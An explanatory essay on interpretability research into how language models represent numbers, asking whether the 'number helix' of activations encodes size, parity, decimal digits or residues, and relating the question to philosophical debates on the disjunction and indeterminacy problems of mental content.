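# Which variable does a curved activation manifold encode? Rival readings of the number helix

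## What does it mean to say that a curved set of activations encodes a variable?

The number helix is a curved arrangement that appears inside language models when they process whole numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted it to the internal states of three mid-sized models. As the numbers increase, their positions advance along one straight direction while also going around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The curve could be read as encoding a number's size, whether it is even, its decimal digits, or several of these together. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, has good methods for finding such curves but weaker ones for determining what they encode, partly because the meaning of "encode" is itself unclear.

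### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word, a fragment of a word, or a short string of digits. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model often used in this research, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so "37" is one token rather than a "3" followed by a "7". A language model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers.

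Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the list at the word "is" can depend on a "Monday" earlier in the sentence. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. The list after a layer equals the list before it plus the contributions of attention and the MLP (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares to an addressable memory because attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) write to some portions of it and read from others.

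An activation here is the list of numbers at one layer of the network for one piece of input. The list typically has thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A reader of an activation is any later part of the network whose behaviour depends on it.

### How averaging traces out a curve

A single activation is hard to interpret because it reflects many features of the surrounding text at once, so researchers usually average over many activations. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. They grouped activations by this count, from 1 to 150, and averaged each group. Averaging tends to cancel variation that is independent of the count, leaving 150 points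 that form a twisting curve when joined in order. Such a curve, or the surface that replaces it when two quantities vary, is called an activation manifold.

Nobody can visualize thousands of dimensions, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. For the character count, six directions capture 95% of the variance, so a six-dimensional projection loses little.

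A probe is a simple model, often just a weighted sum of the activation's entries, trained to predict some property of the input. Gurnee and colleagues trained one to predict the character count and got an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They warn against concluding that the count lies along a line. The probe can predict the count from one direction even though the activations also curve through others, just as height alone gives the number of a step on a spiral staircase.

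### The circle of weekdays

The simplest curved example is a circle of seven points, one for each day of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the activations for the days lie in calendar order around a circle in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Position on the circle identifies the day, and it also suggests a way of doing arithmetic. If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and each is a seventh of a turn (about 51 degrees) past the one before, then "two days after Monday" is a rotation by two steps, which lands on Wednesday. Six days after Saturday is 5 + 6 = 11, and the remainder when 11 is divided by 7, called the residue of 11 mod 7, is 4, which is Friday. Rotating six steps from Saturday goes past Monday and stops at Friday without any division.

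The same method works for numbers. As a number n grows, the pair of values cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) moves around a circle and returns to its starting point every T steps. This pair is a Fourier component of period T, and the part of an activation that behaves this way is its period-T component. With T = 10, the numbers 7, 37 and 47 share a point, so the component gives the units digit (the residue mod 10) but not the tens. With T = 2, there are only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

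A model can have a weekday circle without being able to use it for weekday arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering seven days and seven durations. Of the 49 questions, Llama 3 8B got 29 right and Mistral 7B got 31. GPT-2, which also has the circle, got 8 right, when picking a day at random would give about 7.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) examined word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur near one another and perform no arithmetic. The months form a circle in these models too. How often two months appear together depends mostly on the time between them, and the paper proves that statistics with this symmetry produce vectors built out of Fourier components. A circle can therefore result from how people write about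 the calendar, whether or not anything later in the network rotates it.

For the two models that can do the task, Engels and colleagues then intervened, meaning that they deliberately changed activations during a run. The standard intervention is activation patching. To apply it to addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark run the model on one sum, say 37 + 5, and save the activation at "37". They then run it on another, say 21 + 5, replace the activation at "21" with the saved one, and measure how far the model's score for the answer 42 rises. If it rises a lot, the saved activation carried something that the later computation depends on.

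Engels and colleagues made the test narrower. They trained a probe to place each day on the circle, then replaced the activation's two circle coordinates with those of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this moved the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the angle. This is strong evidence that the position on the circle affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the model rotates anything.

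In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the expected circles in Llama-3.1-8B at the tokens that name the day or month. But at the end of the prompt, where the two inputs come together, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until several layers after the answer had begun to form. The model was doing ordinary addition first. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14, using components with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, before converting 14 into February. When the researchers patched the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and when they patched from months into a sum, it tended to answer 14.

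These results concern one model and would need to be tested on Mistral before being applied to it. They don't contradict the earlier interventions, because later layers can get the starting month from the circle at the word "August" even if they never make use of its circular shape. Anyone who claims that the circle is "used" still has to specify which part of the model uses it and for what.

### Three claims in one word

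Someone who writes that an activation encodes the day of the week may be making any of three claims.

The weakest meaning is that an observer can recover the day from the activation. A successful probe shows this, but the standard is easy to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations for a sentence hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Similarly, if every number has its own activation, a flexible enough probe can recover anything determined by the number, even how many letters are in its English name. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, therefore distinguishes information that a state merely carries from information in a usable format. Information is commonly counted as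 usable if a weighted sum can extract it. This is a sensible convention, though it rests on a guess about what the parts of the network that use the activation can compute.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can hold highly relevant information in an easily decodable form and still have no effect on behaviour. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information the pattern carries about it to perform a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the definition makes claims about representation much less general. The objection is fair, but the weekday case shows why the restriction is useful. The single statement "Llama represents the month on a circle" covers at least two questions, which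 have different answers. Barez and colleagues combine the first two claims when they define a "feature" as a structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

The third claim is that the activation stands for the day. Cases of error show most clearly what this adds. Gurnee and colleagues constructed character sequences that disrupt how the line-breaking model tracks position. Suppose that on one of these sequences the activation falls where a count of 40 normally falls, but the true count is 46. The activation is wrong if it stands for the character count, whereas an activation that only correlates with various things can't be wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation a criterion for representation, but *Representation in large language models* does not include it among its criteria.

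Correlation also leaves too many candidates for what a state represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, and correlation alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) requires a theory of representation to explain how a state can have determinate content when it is statistically related to many things at once. Evidence of use rules out some candidates, since some of the correlated properties will make no difference to any process that reads the state, but it may not leave only one.

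### Vehicles, contents and variables

"Content" in that last demand is a technical term. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introductory essay, gives the example of a map, where the lines on the paper are vehicles and the territory is the content. The essay also collects passages in which interpretability researchers use "feature" sometimes for something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes for something in the input, such as a dog's snout.

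The distinction between vehicle and content matters for a curved manifold because the curve is a property of the vehicle, the activations, and the variable they encode need not have the same shape. This is easy to forget with weekdays, which are cyclic and whose activations form a circle. Years are not cyclic, but Karkada and colleagues find that their activations form an open curve with ripples. These ripples are higher-frequency Fourier components, and they don't imply that history repeats at those intervals.

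A variable is a quantity that can take a range of values. Day of the week has seven, the units digit has ten, and parity has two. "Is a Tuesday" is a yes-or-no property that picks out one value of day of the week. A network could in principle keep seven unrelated markers, one for each day, without having a day-of-the-week variable. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests that if the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" falls between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of an underlying continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues found something close to this in Mistral 7B, where "very late" on a given day shifts the activation towards the next day and "very early" shifts it towards the day before. Interventions can provide similar evidence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that when researchers move activations gradually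 from the average point for one value to the average point for another, outputs such as colour names and descriptions of temperature also change smoothly.

Weekdays have an obvious candidate for the encoded variable, but numbers have several. The activation for 37 is also the activation for an odd number, a number that ends in 7 and a number in the thirties, so it isn't clear which of these it encodes.

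## Which variables fit the same number helix?

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the activation for a whole number a with one formula:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The nine entries in brackets depend only on the number. One is the number itself, and the other eight give its positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix of constants that assigns each entry a direction in activation space and a strength along that direction. The researchers chose the entries, and only C comes from the network. A different list of entries that traced the same points would fit equally well.

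### How the helix was fitted

Kantamneni and Tegmark identified the periods mainly in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and a single token for each whole number up to 361. They ran it on 360 of these numbers, saved the activations after the first layer and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a series repeats at each possible period. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. The peak at 2 disappears when the sample has 361 numbers instead of 360. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and rely on later tests to justify keeping period 2.

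They included period 100 for different reasons, partly because its strength was considerable and partly because people write numbers in base 10. They were rightly wary of long periods, because any slow trend in the data also adds strength there. Since they built a decimal assumption into the formula before fitting it, the period-100 circle in the result is weak evidence that the model itself divides numbers into hundreds.

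To fit the formula, they took the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 in addition problems and used PCA to reduce them to 100 dimensions. They then used linear regression to find the values of C that brought the formula closest to the reduced activations, and reversed the PCA step to map the result back to the full space. They did this for combinations of one to four periods. The periodic part, at least, also appears in models other than GPT-J. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that six models from three families have wave-like codes for numbers in ordinary sentences.

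Kantamneni and Tegmark stop the fit at 99 because the first principal component of GPT-J's activations jumps at 100 in a sample that runs to 360. From 0 to 99, the component rises almost linearly with the number. They conclude that three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different space.

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found such a break in all six models tested. The study compared two predictions about the distance between the activations for two numbers. In one, the distance depends only on the gap between the numbers' logarithms. The other adds a fixed extra distance when the numbers have different digit counts, and it fitted better, raising the rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 at 10 and by 0.16 to 0.48 at 100. At control points where the digit count doesn't change, adding the extra distance made the fit worse (at 15) or improved it by at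 most 0.04 (at 150). Tokenization can't be the whole cause, because Llama 3 represents 99 and 100 as one token each and still shows the break. The activations therefore also reflect the number of digits, which the helix formula doesn't include.

### The coordinates of 37

The number 37 has these positions on the helix:

| Component | Remainder of 37 | Angle | Cosine and sine | Numbers from 0 to 99 in the same place |
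|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1 | 180° | −1, 0 | All 50 odd numbers |
| Period 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81, 0.59 | 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on, 20 in all |
| Period 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31, −0.95 | 7, 17, 27 and so on, 10 in all |
| Period 100 | 37 | 133.2° | −0.68, 0.73 | Only 37 |
| Line | – | – | Position 37 | Only 37 |

Each angle is the remainder divided by the period, times 360°. For period 2, the sine is zero for every whole number, so the component has only two points.

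How close two numbers are on the helix depends on the component. The number 38 is next to 37 on the line and only 3.6° away on the period-100 circle, but opposite it on the period-2 component. The number 87 coincides with 37 on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 but is opposite it on the period-100 circle. A researcher will therefore see numbers ordered by size on the line but grouped by last digit on the period-10 circle.

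### Every property of a number is a property of its point

Each number from 0 to 99 has its own point on the helix, so the point determines whether the number is prime, just as it determines the number's parity and tens digit. Feucht and colleagues point out that the period-100 circle alone would be enough, since it gives each of the hundred numbers a different position. Therefore, the fact that an activation determines a property is no reason to say that it encodes that property rather than another.

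If the shorter periods add no information, a model probably keeps them because they make its representation of a number more robust to noise. Neighbouring numbers on the period-100 circle are only about 6% of the circle's radius apart, so a small disturbance can turn 37 into 38. On the period-2 component, 37 and 38 are as far apart as two points can be. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, describe a similar split in a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on sums. Long-period components favour answers of roughly the right size, and short-period components distinguish the right answer from its neighbours.

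Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how far a line alone could get. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and then added numbers by adding their positions along the line. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while the model was right more than 80% of the time. A number's exact position on the line would determine its parity, but in practice the line is too imprecise to supply it. This narrows the possible readings slightly, because anyone who claims that the helix encodes parity can be asked which component supplies it and how reliably.

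Some overlaps remain even without noise. The tens digit of a two-digit number is the number minus its units digit, divided by ten, so for 37 it is (37 − 7)/10 = 3. Any two of size, units digit and tens digit therefore determine the third. A model that stores size and the units digit holds the same information as a model that stores both digits.

### Units digit, or parity together with the residue mod 5?

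The last digit of 37 is 7, so the number is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Those two facts also determine the last digit, because 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. In general, if p is the parity (0 for even, 1 for odd) and q is the remainder mod 5, the last digit is the remainder when 5p + 6q is divided by 10. For 37, this sum is 5 + 12 = 17, which gives 7.

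This is a case of the Chinese remainder theorem. When two whole numbers have no common factor above 1, the remainders on division by each of them determine the remainder on division by their product, and vice versa. So no choice of whole number as input can distinguish "the model encodes the units digit" from "the model encodes parity and the residue mod 5".

They could still differ in how a network learns and stores them, and experiments in other number bases give some evidence on this. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Fifteen is the product of 3 and 5, which have no common factor, and the base-15 models developed clear residues mod 3, 5 and 15. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so it has no such split. The base-16 models developed peaks at arbitrary periods, and probes for residues did no better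 than chance. If networks learned the last digit as one variable in any base, the base-16 models should have developed clear residues too. The result favours the pair of smaller residues, though only for models trained solely on addition.

### Three peaks from one variable

One variable with ten values can produce all three peaks, at periods 2, 5 and 10. Anything that repeats every ten steps is the sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 (10 divided by 1 through 5). The waves with shorter periods are harmonics of the period-10 wave. Ten points spaced evenly in order around a perfect circle use only the period-10 wave. Any other arrangement of the ten digits adds harmonics, so a slightly irregular layout is enough to produce the peaks at 5 and 2 as well.

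In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model to multiply four-digit numbers. Each digit was its own token, so no token stood for a multi-digit number such as 37. In the model's last layer, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of a parallel one. Digits that differ by 5 sit opposite each other. A constant and waves of periods 10, 5 and 2 account for a median of 99% of the variance in that layer. Adding the other two harmonics guarantees a perfect fit, because the fit then has ten adjustable coefficients and can match any ten values.

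The prism can be described equally naturally using the Chinese remainder theorem. Position along its long axis gives parity, and position around the pentagon gives the residue mod 5. These two values together determine the digit, so the same prism can be read as encoding either one ten-valued variable or a pair of smaller ones.

The strength of the period-10 wave helps narrow down which variables fit. Suppose that an activation is the sum of one part that depends only on parity and one that depends only on the residue mod 5. The parity part can contribute only period 2, and the other part only periods 5 and 2.5, so period 10 cannot appear. In GPT-J, however, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the components generally get stronger as the period gets longer, so the period-10 circle is among the larger ones. Some part of GPT-J's activations must therefore depend on parity and the residue mod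 5 jointly, as a units digit does.

Ten unrelated markers, one for each digit, don't fit well either. If all ten were equally far apart, the peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 3.33, 5 and 10 would be equally tall. Zhou and colleagues found that all of these except 3.33 stood out in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL (the vectors the model first converts its tokens into).

Even and odd digits alternate around a perfect circle of ten points, so no weighted sum of the two coordinates can separate them. Adding a period-2 harmonic makes this separation possible, so harmonics can also be useful to later computation. The model may have learned this harmonic because later layers use parity, or the harmonic may be a by-product of an irregular circle of digits. The spectrum would show the same peak in both cases.

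Fu and colleagues prove that if a set of numbers contains each last digit equally often, averaging the activations of all numbers with the same last digit cancels every wave except those with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The total spread among the ten averages is then proportional to the summed strength of these waves. A peak at period 5 therefore counts equally towards separating the residues mod 5 and separating the last digits.

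They also warn against drawing conclusions from the peaks alone. Their example places each number from 0 to 999 on a line at A × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit). When A is 5 and B is 0.03, the numbers fall into ten separate groups by last digit. When B is raised to 31, the groups interleave and the best linear classifier identifies the last digit barely more often than chance, yet the wave of period 10 is exactly as strong as before. When A is 1 and B is 10, the formula gives the number itself, so changing the two constants is enough to turn a code for last digits into a code for size.

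Feucht and colleagues come closer to showing that the model uses each period separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified 28 neurons that perform most of one layer's computation of a sum. The neurons form non-overlapping groups, one for each period. This fits several small variables better than a single units digit, but it isn't decisive, because separate groups of neurons could also be a way of building one digit in parts.

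### Tens digit, or position within the hundred?

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose a rival to the helix in which each decimal digit has its own circle, with digit t at the angle t × 36°. The units digit's circle is the period-10 circle. The tens digit's circle is new, because all the numbers from 30 to 39 share one point at 108°, and the position jumps to 144° at 40.

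On the period-100 circle, 30 is also at 108° and 40 is also at 144°, but the numbers between them advance in steps of 3.6°. At 37 the two accounts differ by 7 × 3.6° = 25.2°. The difference is largest, at 32.4°, for numbers that end in 9. The actual disagreement is smaller, because a fitted circle can rotate freely. Turning the tens-digit circle forward by 16.2° brings every number to within 16.2° of its place on the smooth circle.

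The two accounts therefore differ only in whether the activation moves in steps or smoothly, and the steps are hard to detect. If a model had a perfect tens-digit circle and nothing else, a smooth circle of period 100 would explain 97% of the variance. Most of the remainder would be in waves with periods of about 11.1 and 9.1, which carry roughly 1.2% and 0.8% of the variance. A researcher who fits only periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 would miss these waves.

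Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a period-100 helix to the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected the left-out numbers onto it. The number 93 landed between 89 and 95, as expected if position changes smoothly with the number. If the circle encoded only the tens digit, 93 would share a point with 95. But ordinary scatter could also push one number slightly towards its neighbours, so this is only weak evidence for a smooth curve.

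The other periods in Llama-3.1-8B suggest the opposite. Feucht and colleagues reliably recovered periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The last three are the first three multiplied by ten, as one would expect if the model coded the tens digit in the same way as the units digit. A period of 20, for instance, fits the parity of the tens digit, which is even for 0 to 9, odd for 10 to 19, and so on. All six periods also divide 100, so one irregular loop of a hundred points could contain them too, but that would not explain why 4 and 25, which also divide 100, are missing.

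Researchers move easily between the two descriptions. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) includes a number encoder hand-built from smooth circles whose periods are all powers of ten, and describes these circles as making decimal-scale information available. Kantamneni and Tegmark remark in their conclusion that decimal digits are a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. The looseness is understandable because the gap is at most 32.4°, but a variable that changes in steps and one that changes smoothly would give different results if someone moved an activation part of the way from 37 to 38.

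### Size, or size within the hundred?

The fit covers only the numbers from 0 to 99, for which a and a mod 100 are equal. Over this range, the formula's straight line and its period-100 circle are partly interchangeable. The sine of 2πa/100 has a correlation of −0.78 with a, so a regression can attribute some of the same variation to either term. The line seems to favour size, since a residue would return to its starting point, but this overlap weakens that evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark report a related overlap between the directions that C assigns to these two terms.

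The break at 100 in GPT-J prevents a simple test of the rival readings on larger numbers. If the helix continued unchanged past 99, 137 would coincide with 37 on all four circles and differ only on the line, but GPT-J uses a different space for three-digit numbers and so continues neither pattern. Llama-3.1-8B may be able to separate the hundreds from the last two digits. When Feucht and colleagues moved its internal state for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model leaned towards 114 as well as 14.

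The line may not be straight either. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that models store size on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances, so 10 is as far from 20 as 40 is from 80. The paper reports that the logarithm of the number accounts for 55–63% of the variation in distances between activations, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits. It also explains that probes for plain size still do well because a logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short range. The variable would still be size, but on a logarithmic scale rather than a linear one.

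The readings agree over most of the range that researchers usually test. They come apart in the following places:

| Reading | How it accounts for the helix | What it predicts that its rivals do not |
|---|---|---|
| Size on an even scale | The line holds the number, and the circles make it more precise | 10 to 20 is as far along the line as 80 to 90, and 137 lies beyond 99 |
| Size on a logarithmic scale | The apparent line is part of a gentle curve | 10 to 20 is as far as 40 to 80 |
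| Residue mod 100 | The circles hold the number, and the line is partly an effect of the limited range | 137 falls on 37, and 99 is next to 0 |
| Units digit and tens digit | Periods 10, 5 and 2 belong to the units, and 100, 50 and 20 to the tens | The tens part stays still from 30 to 39 and jumps at 40, leaving faint waves of periods 11.1 and 9.1 |
| Units digit as one variable | Periods 5 and 2 are harmonics of period 10 | Later layers use the three components together, and a change to one alone gives no coherent digit |
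| Parity and residue mod 5, stored separately | Periods 2 and 5 belong to different variables | No period-10 component is needed, and changing parity alone turns a last digit of 7 into 2 |
| Several variables at once | Each component serves a purpose of its own | Different readers depend on different components, and removing one component harms some tasks and spares others |

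## Is this the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind?

Philosophers of mind have long argued about how a brain state comes to mean one thing when several descriptions fit it equally well. *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies the best-known version of this puzzle, the disjunction problem, to neural networks. Some of the rival readings of the number helix are instances of the same problem, but the readings coincide for different reasons, and evidence that separates one pair can be useless for another.

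### Information and error

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from natural signs. According to the theory's central definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state indicates a condition if, given the state, the probability of the condition is 1, as long as certain background conditions hold. For example, a ringing doorbell normally indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them too, and the ringing would no longer indicate a person. The condition doesn't have to cause the state, because the two may share a cause, but the connection can't be a coincidence.

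The simplest theory of content built on this idea is that a state means whatever it indicates. This gives activations for numbers too many meanings. An activation that occurs only when the model reads "37" indicates that the number is odd, ends in 7, is prime and lies in the thirties.

The theory also leaves no room for mistakes, since a state that indicates a cow can't occur without one. Jerry Fodor raised a related objection to causal theories, on which a state means whatever causes it. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a cow, but a horse on a dark night also triggers it. We would naturally say that the person has mistaken the horse for a cow. But because horses cause the state as well as cows, a causal theory implies that the state means "cow or horse", so the person has made no mistake. This is called the disjunction problem, and it arises for any apparent error,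 because whatever causes the state becomes part of its meaning.

Teleological theories, one family of replies, tie content to what a state was selected or trained to do. Fodor's own reply, asymmetric dependence, ties content to the causal connection that the others depend on. Horses set off the state only because they can look like cows and cows set it off, so if cows stopped setting it off, horses would stop too. But cows would still set it off if horses stopped, perhaps because the person learned to recognize horses in the dark. The state means "cow" because the horse connection depends on the cow connection and not the reverse.

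The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* breaks the theory into three conditions. A state means X if it is a law that Xs cause the state, if anything else that causes it does so only because Xs do (and not the other way round), and if this dependence holds at a single moment. The last condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs, whose salivation doesn't mean food even though a bell causes it only because food did so earlier.

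One objection to this theory is especially relevant to language models. A microelectrode could produce the brain state directly even if cows never did, which violates the second condition. Activation patching violates it in the same way. Researchers can write the activation for "37" into a run whose text contains no 37, and they could still do so if "37" no longer produced that activation. A defender of the theory could reply that only causes that reach the network through its input text should count. That restriction is sensible, but it adds to Fodor's conditions.

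### Flies, food and small dark things

The standard example of indeterminate content is the internal state that makes a frog shoot out its tongue when a small, dark object moves quickly across its field of view. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists three plausible contents for this state: that there is a fly, that there is food, and that there is a small dark moving thing. Ancestral frogs detected small dark moving things in order to catch flies, and caught flies in order to eat. Each step helps explain why the mechanism survived, so its history doesn't favour any one of the three contents.

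The choice affects what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at an airgun pellet has made an error if its state means "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". Bergman also reports that the state is more often true on the "small dark moving thing" reading, but that a true state is more useful to the frog on the "food" reading.

The fly case differs from that of the cow and the horse, where two kinds of animal cause the state and the difficulty is to exclude one of them. A single fly is both food and a small dark moving thing. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga discusses a similar case, in which neurons guide a dragonfly towards mosquitoes, and distinguishes two sources of indeterminacy. The first is the causal chain, which runs from the mosquito through the light it reflects to the pattern on the dragonfly's retina. The second is the mosquito's many properties,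 such as being small, black and nutritious. The parity, size and last digit of 37 are all properties of one number, so most of the disagreement over what the helix encodes resembles the second.

Artiga defines the indeterminacy problem as a defect in theories that support several contents for a state when science and common sense support only one. This definition fits the frog better than the helix. People disagree about what the frog's state means, but they tend to assume it means one thing. Neither science nor common sense has established that the activation for 37 has a single content, so assigning it several does not make a theory defective.

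Artiga also rejects the proposal that the dragonfly's neurons represent all the candidates together, since no scientist would say they mean "black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous mosquito". The proposal is less strange for the helix, because its several components could represent different things.

### How the rival readings coincide

Two properties are coextensive if they are true of exactly the same cases. Some rival readings of the helix are coextensive and some aren't, and those that are coincide for different reasons:

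| Rival readings | Why they coincide | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Parity and size | They don't, but one activation carries both | Any two numbers that match in one and differ in the other |
| The number and its written numeral | People usually write numbers in decimal digits | "Thirty-seven", or a bus with the route number 37 |
| The number and its residue mod 100 | The sample stops at 99 | 137 |
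| "Ends in 7" and "odd, with remainder 2 on division by 5" | Arithmetic guarantees it | No input |

The numbers 37 and 38 are close in size but differ in parity, while 37 and 91 are both odd but differ more in size. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the height of mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same device can serve as either a thermometer or a pressure gauge. The tube mixes both influences in a single height, whereas an activation can keep parity and size in separate components for different readers to use. There may be no reason to choose between "it encodes parity" and "it encodes size", since each can be true of a different component.

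A single component can still have a content that looks disjunctive. The period-10 component is the same for 7, 17, 27 and so on, so it could be said to mean "7 or 17 or 27 …". This disjunction is harmless because "ends in 7" covers every case, so responding to 17 isn't a mistake. Fodor accepted that some contents really are disjunctive, in a passage quoted in Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality*. To solve the disjunction problem, a theory therefore has to distinguish a state that properly covers several cases from one that has a single content and sometimes misrepresents; it can't just ban disjunctions.

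The model receives the token "37", and everything it computes about size or divisibility depends on that token. Deciding whether an activation represents the numeral or the number is like deciding whether a visual state represents the pattern on the retina or the dog that produced it. Roche and Sober call this the distality problem and distinguish it from the disjunction problem, which concerns alternatives at the same point in the causal chain. They examine eight theories that determine content from probabilities and causal relations alone, along with 240 combinations of them. Some solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solves both.

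Unlike a dog, the number 37 is an abstract object, so it can't cause an activation. If an activation could represent only its causes, the numeral would be its content by default. But causal theorists usually concede that their conditions don't cover symbols like "+", and leave these to other theories, such as those that explain a symbol's meaning by its relations to other symbols. Dretske's notion of indication is more permissive because it doesn't require causation.

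Researchers can at least separate the number from the numeral by changing the input. "Thirty-seven" and "XXXVII" express the same number in different notation, while a bus route can be called 37 without there being 37 of anything. If "thirty-seven" led to the same position on the helix as "37", that would be evidence that the helix encodes the number, whereas a helix that appeared only for digits would suggest that it encodes the numeral. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) raises the general question of whether a language model's states are mainly about words or also about the world. He calls the question tricky, but thinks that language models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

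From 0 to 99, a number equals its residue mod 100. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) builds a puzzle from a similar overlap. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All of this person's past answers fit both plus and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125, and a sceptic asks what makes this the right answer rather than 5. The person's disposition to say 125 doesn't settle the question, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a list of dispositions doesn't show which answers are mistakes.

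In Kripke's example, the person has never added numbers beyond the limit, whereas the limit at 99 comes from the researchers' choice of sample. GPT-J's training data included many larger numbers, and anyone can run the model on 137. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer provides a closer parallel to quus. Its single-token numbers stop at 999, and every number up to that point equals its residue mod 1,000. A larger number is split into several tokens, so it has no single-token activation to compare with the one for 37.

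Running GPT-J on 137 doesn't settle the matter either, because of the break at 100. Someone who thinks the helix encodes size and someone who thinks it encodes the residue can both say that the model switches to a second code for three-digit numbers. Kripke's point about dispositions applies here. We have to interpret what a system does outside the original range before we can use it to show what the system's states meant inside that range.

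Artiga would set some of these alternatives aside. One example is the content "mosquito or flying pig", which resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented property "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Following Kim Sterelny, Artiga argues that distinguishing natural properties from properties like grue is a general philosophical problem, so leaving it unsolved is not a flaw in a theory of content. This is a fair reason to ignore quus, but a weaker reason to ignore the residue mod 100, because a position on a circle is a very natural way to store a residue and a less natural way to store size.

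### Readings that no input can separate

In the frog's case, the candidates do not all apply to the same inputs. A pellet is a small dark moving thing but not a fly, and a poisonous fly is a fly but not food. The dispute is about which of the frog's responses are mistakes. No input could separate "ends in 7" from "odd, with remainder 2 on division by 5" in this way, because every number that has one property necessarily has the other.

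The closest parallel in philosophy is W. V. Quine's point that wherever there is a cow, there are also undetached parts of a cow. A commenter in the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* points out that the relations that theories of content propose between mental states and cows also hold between mental states and cow parts.

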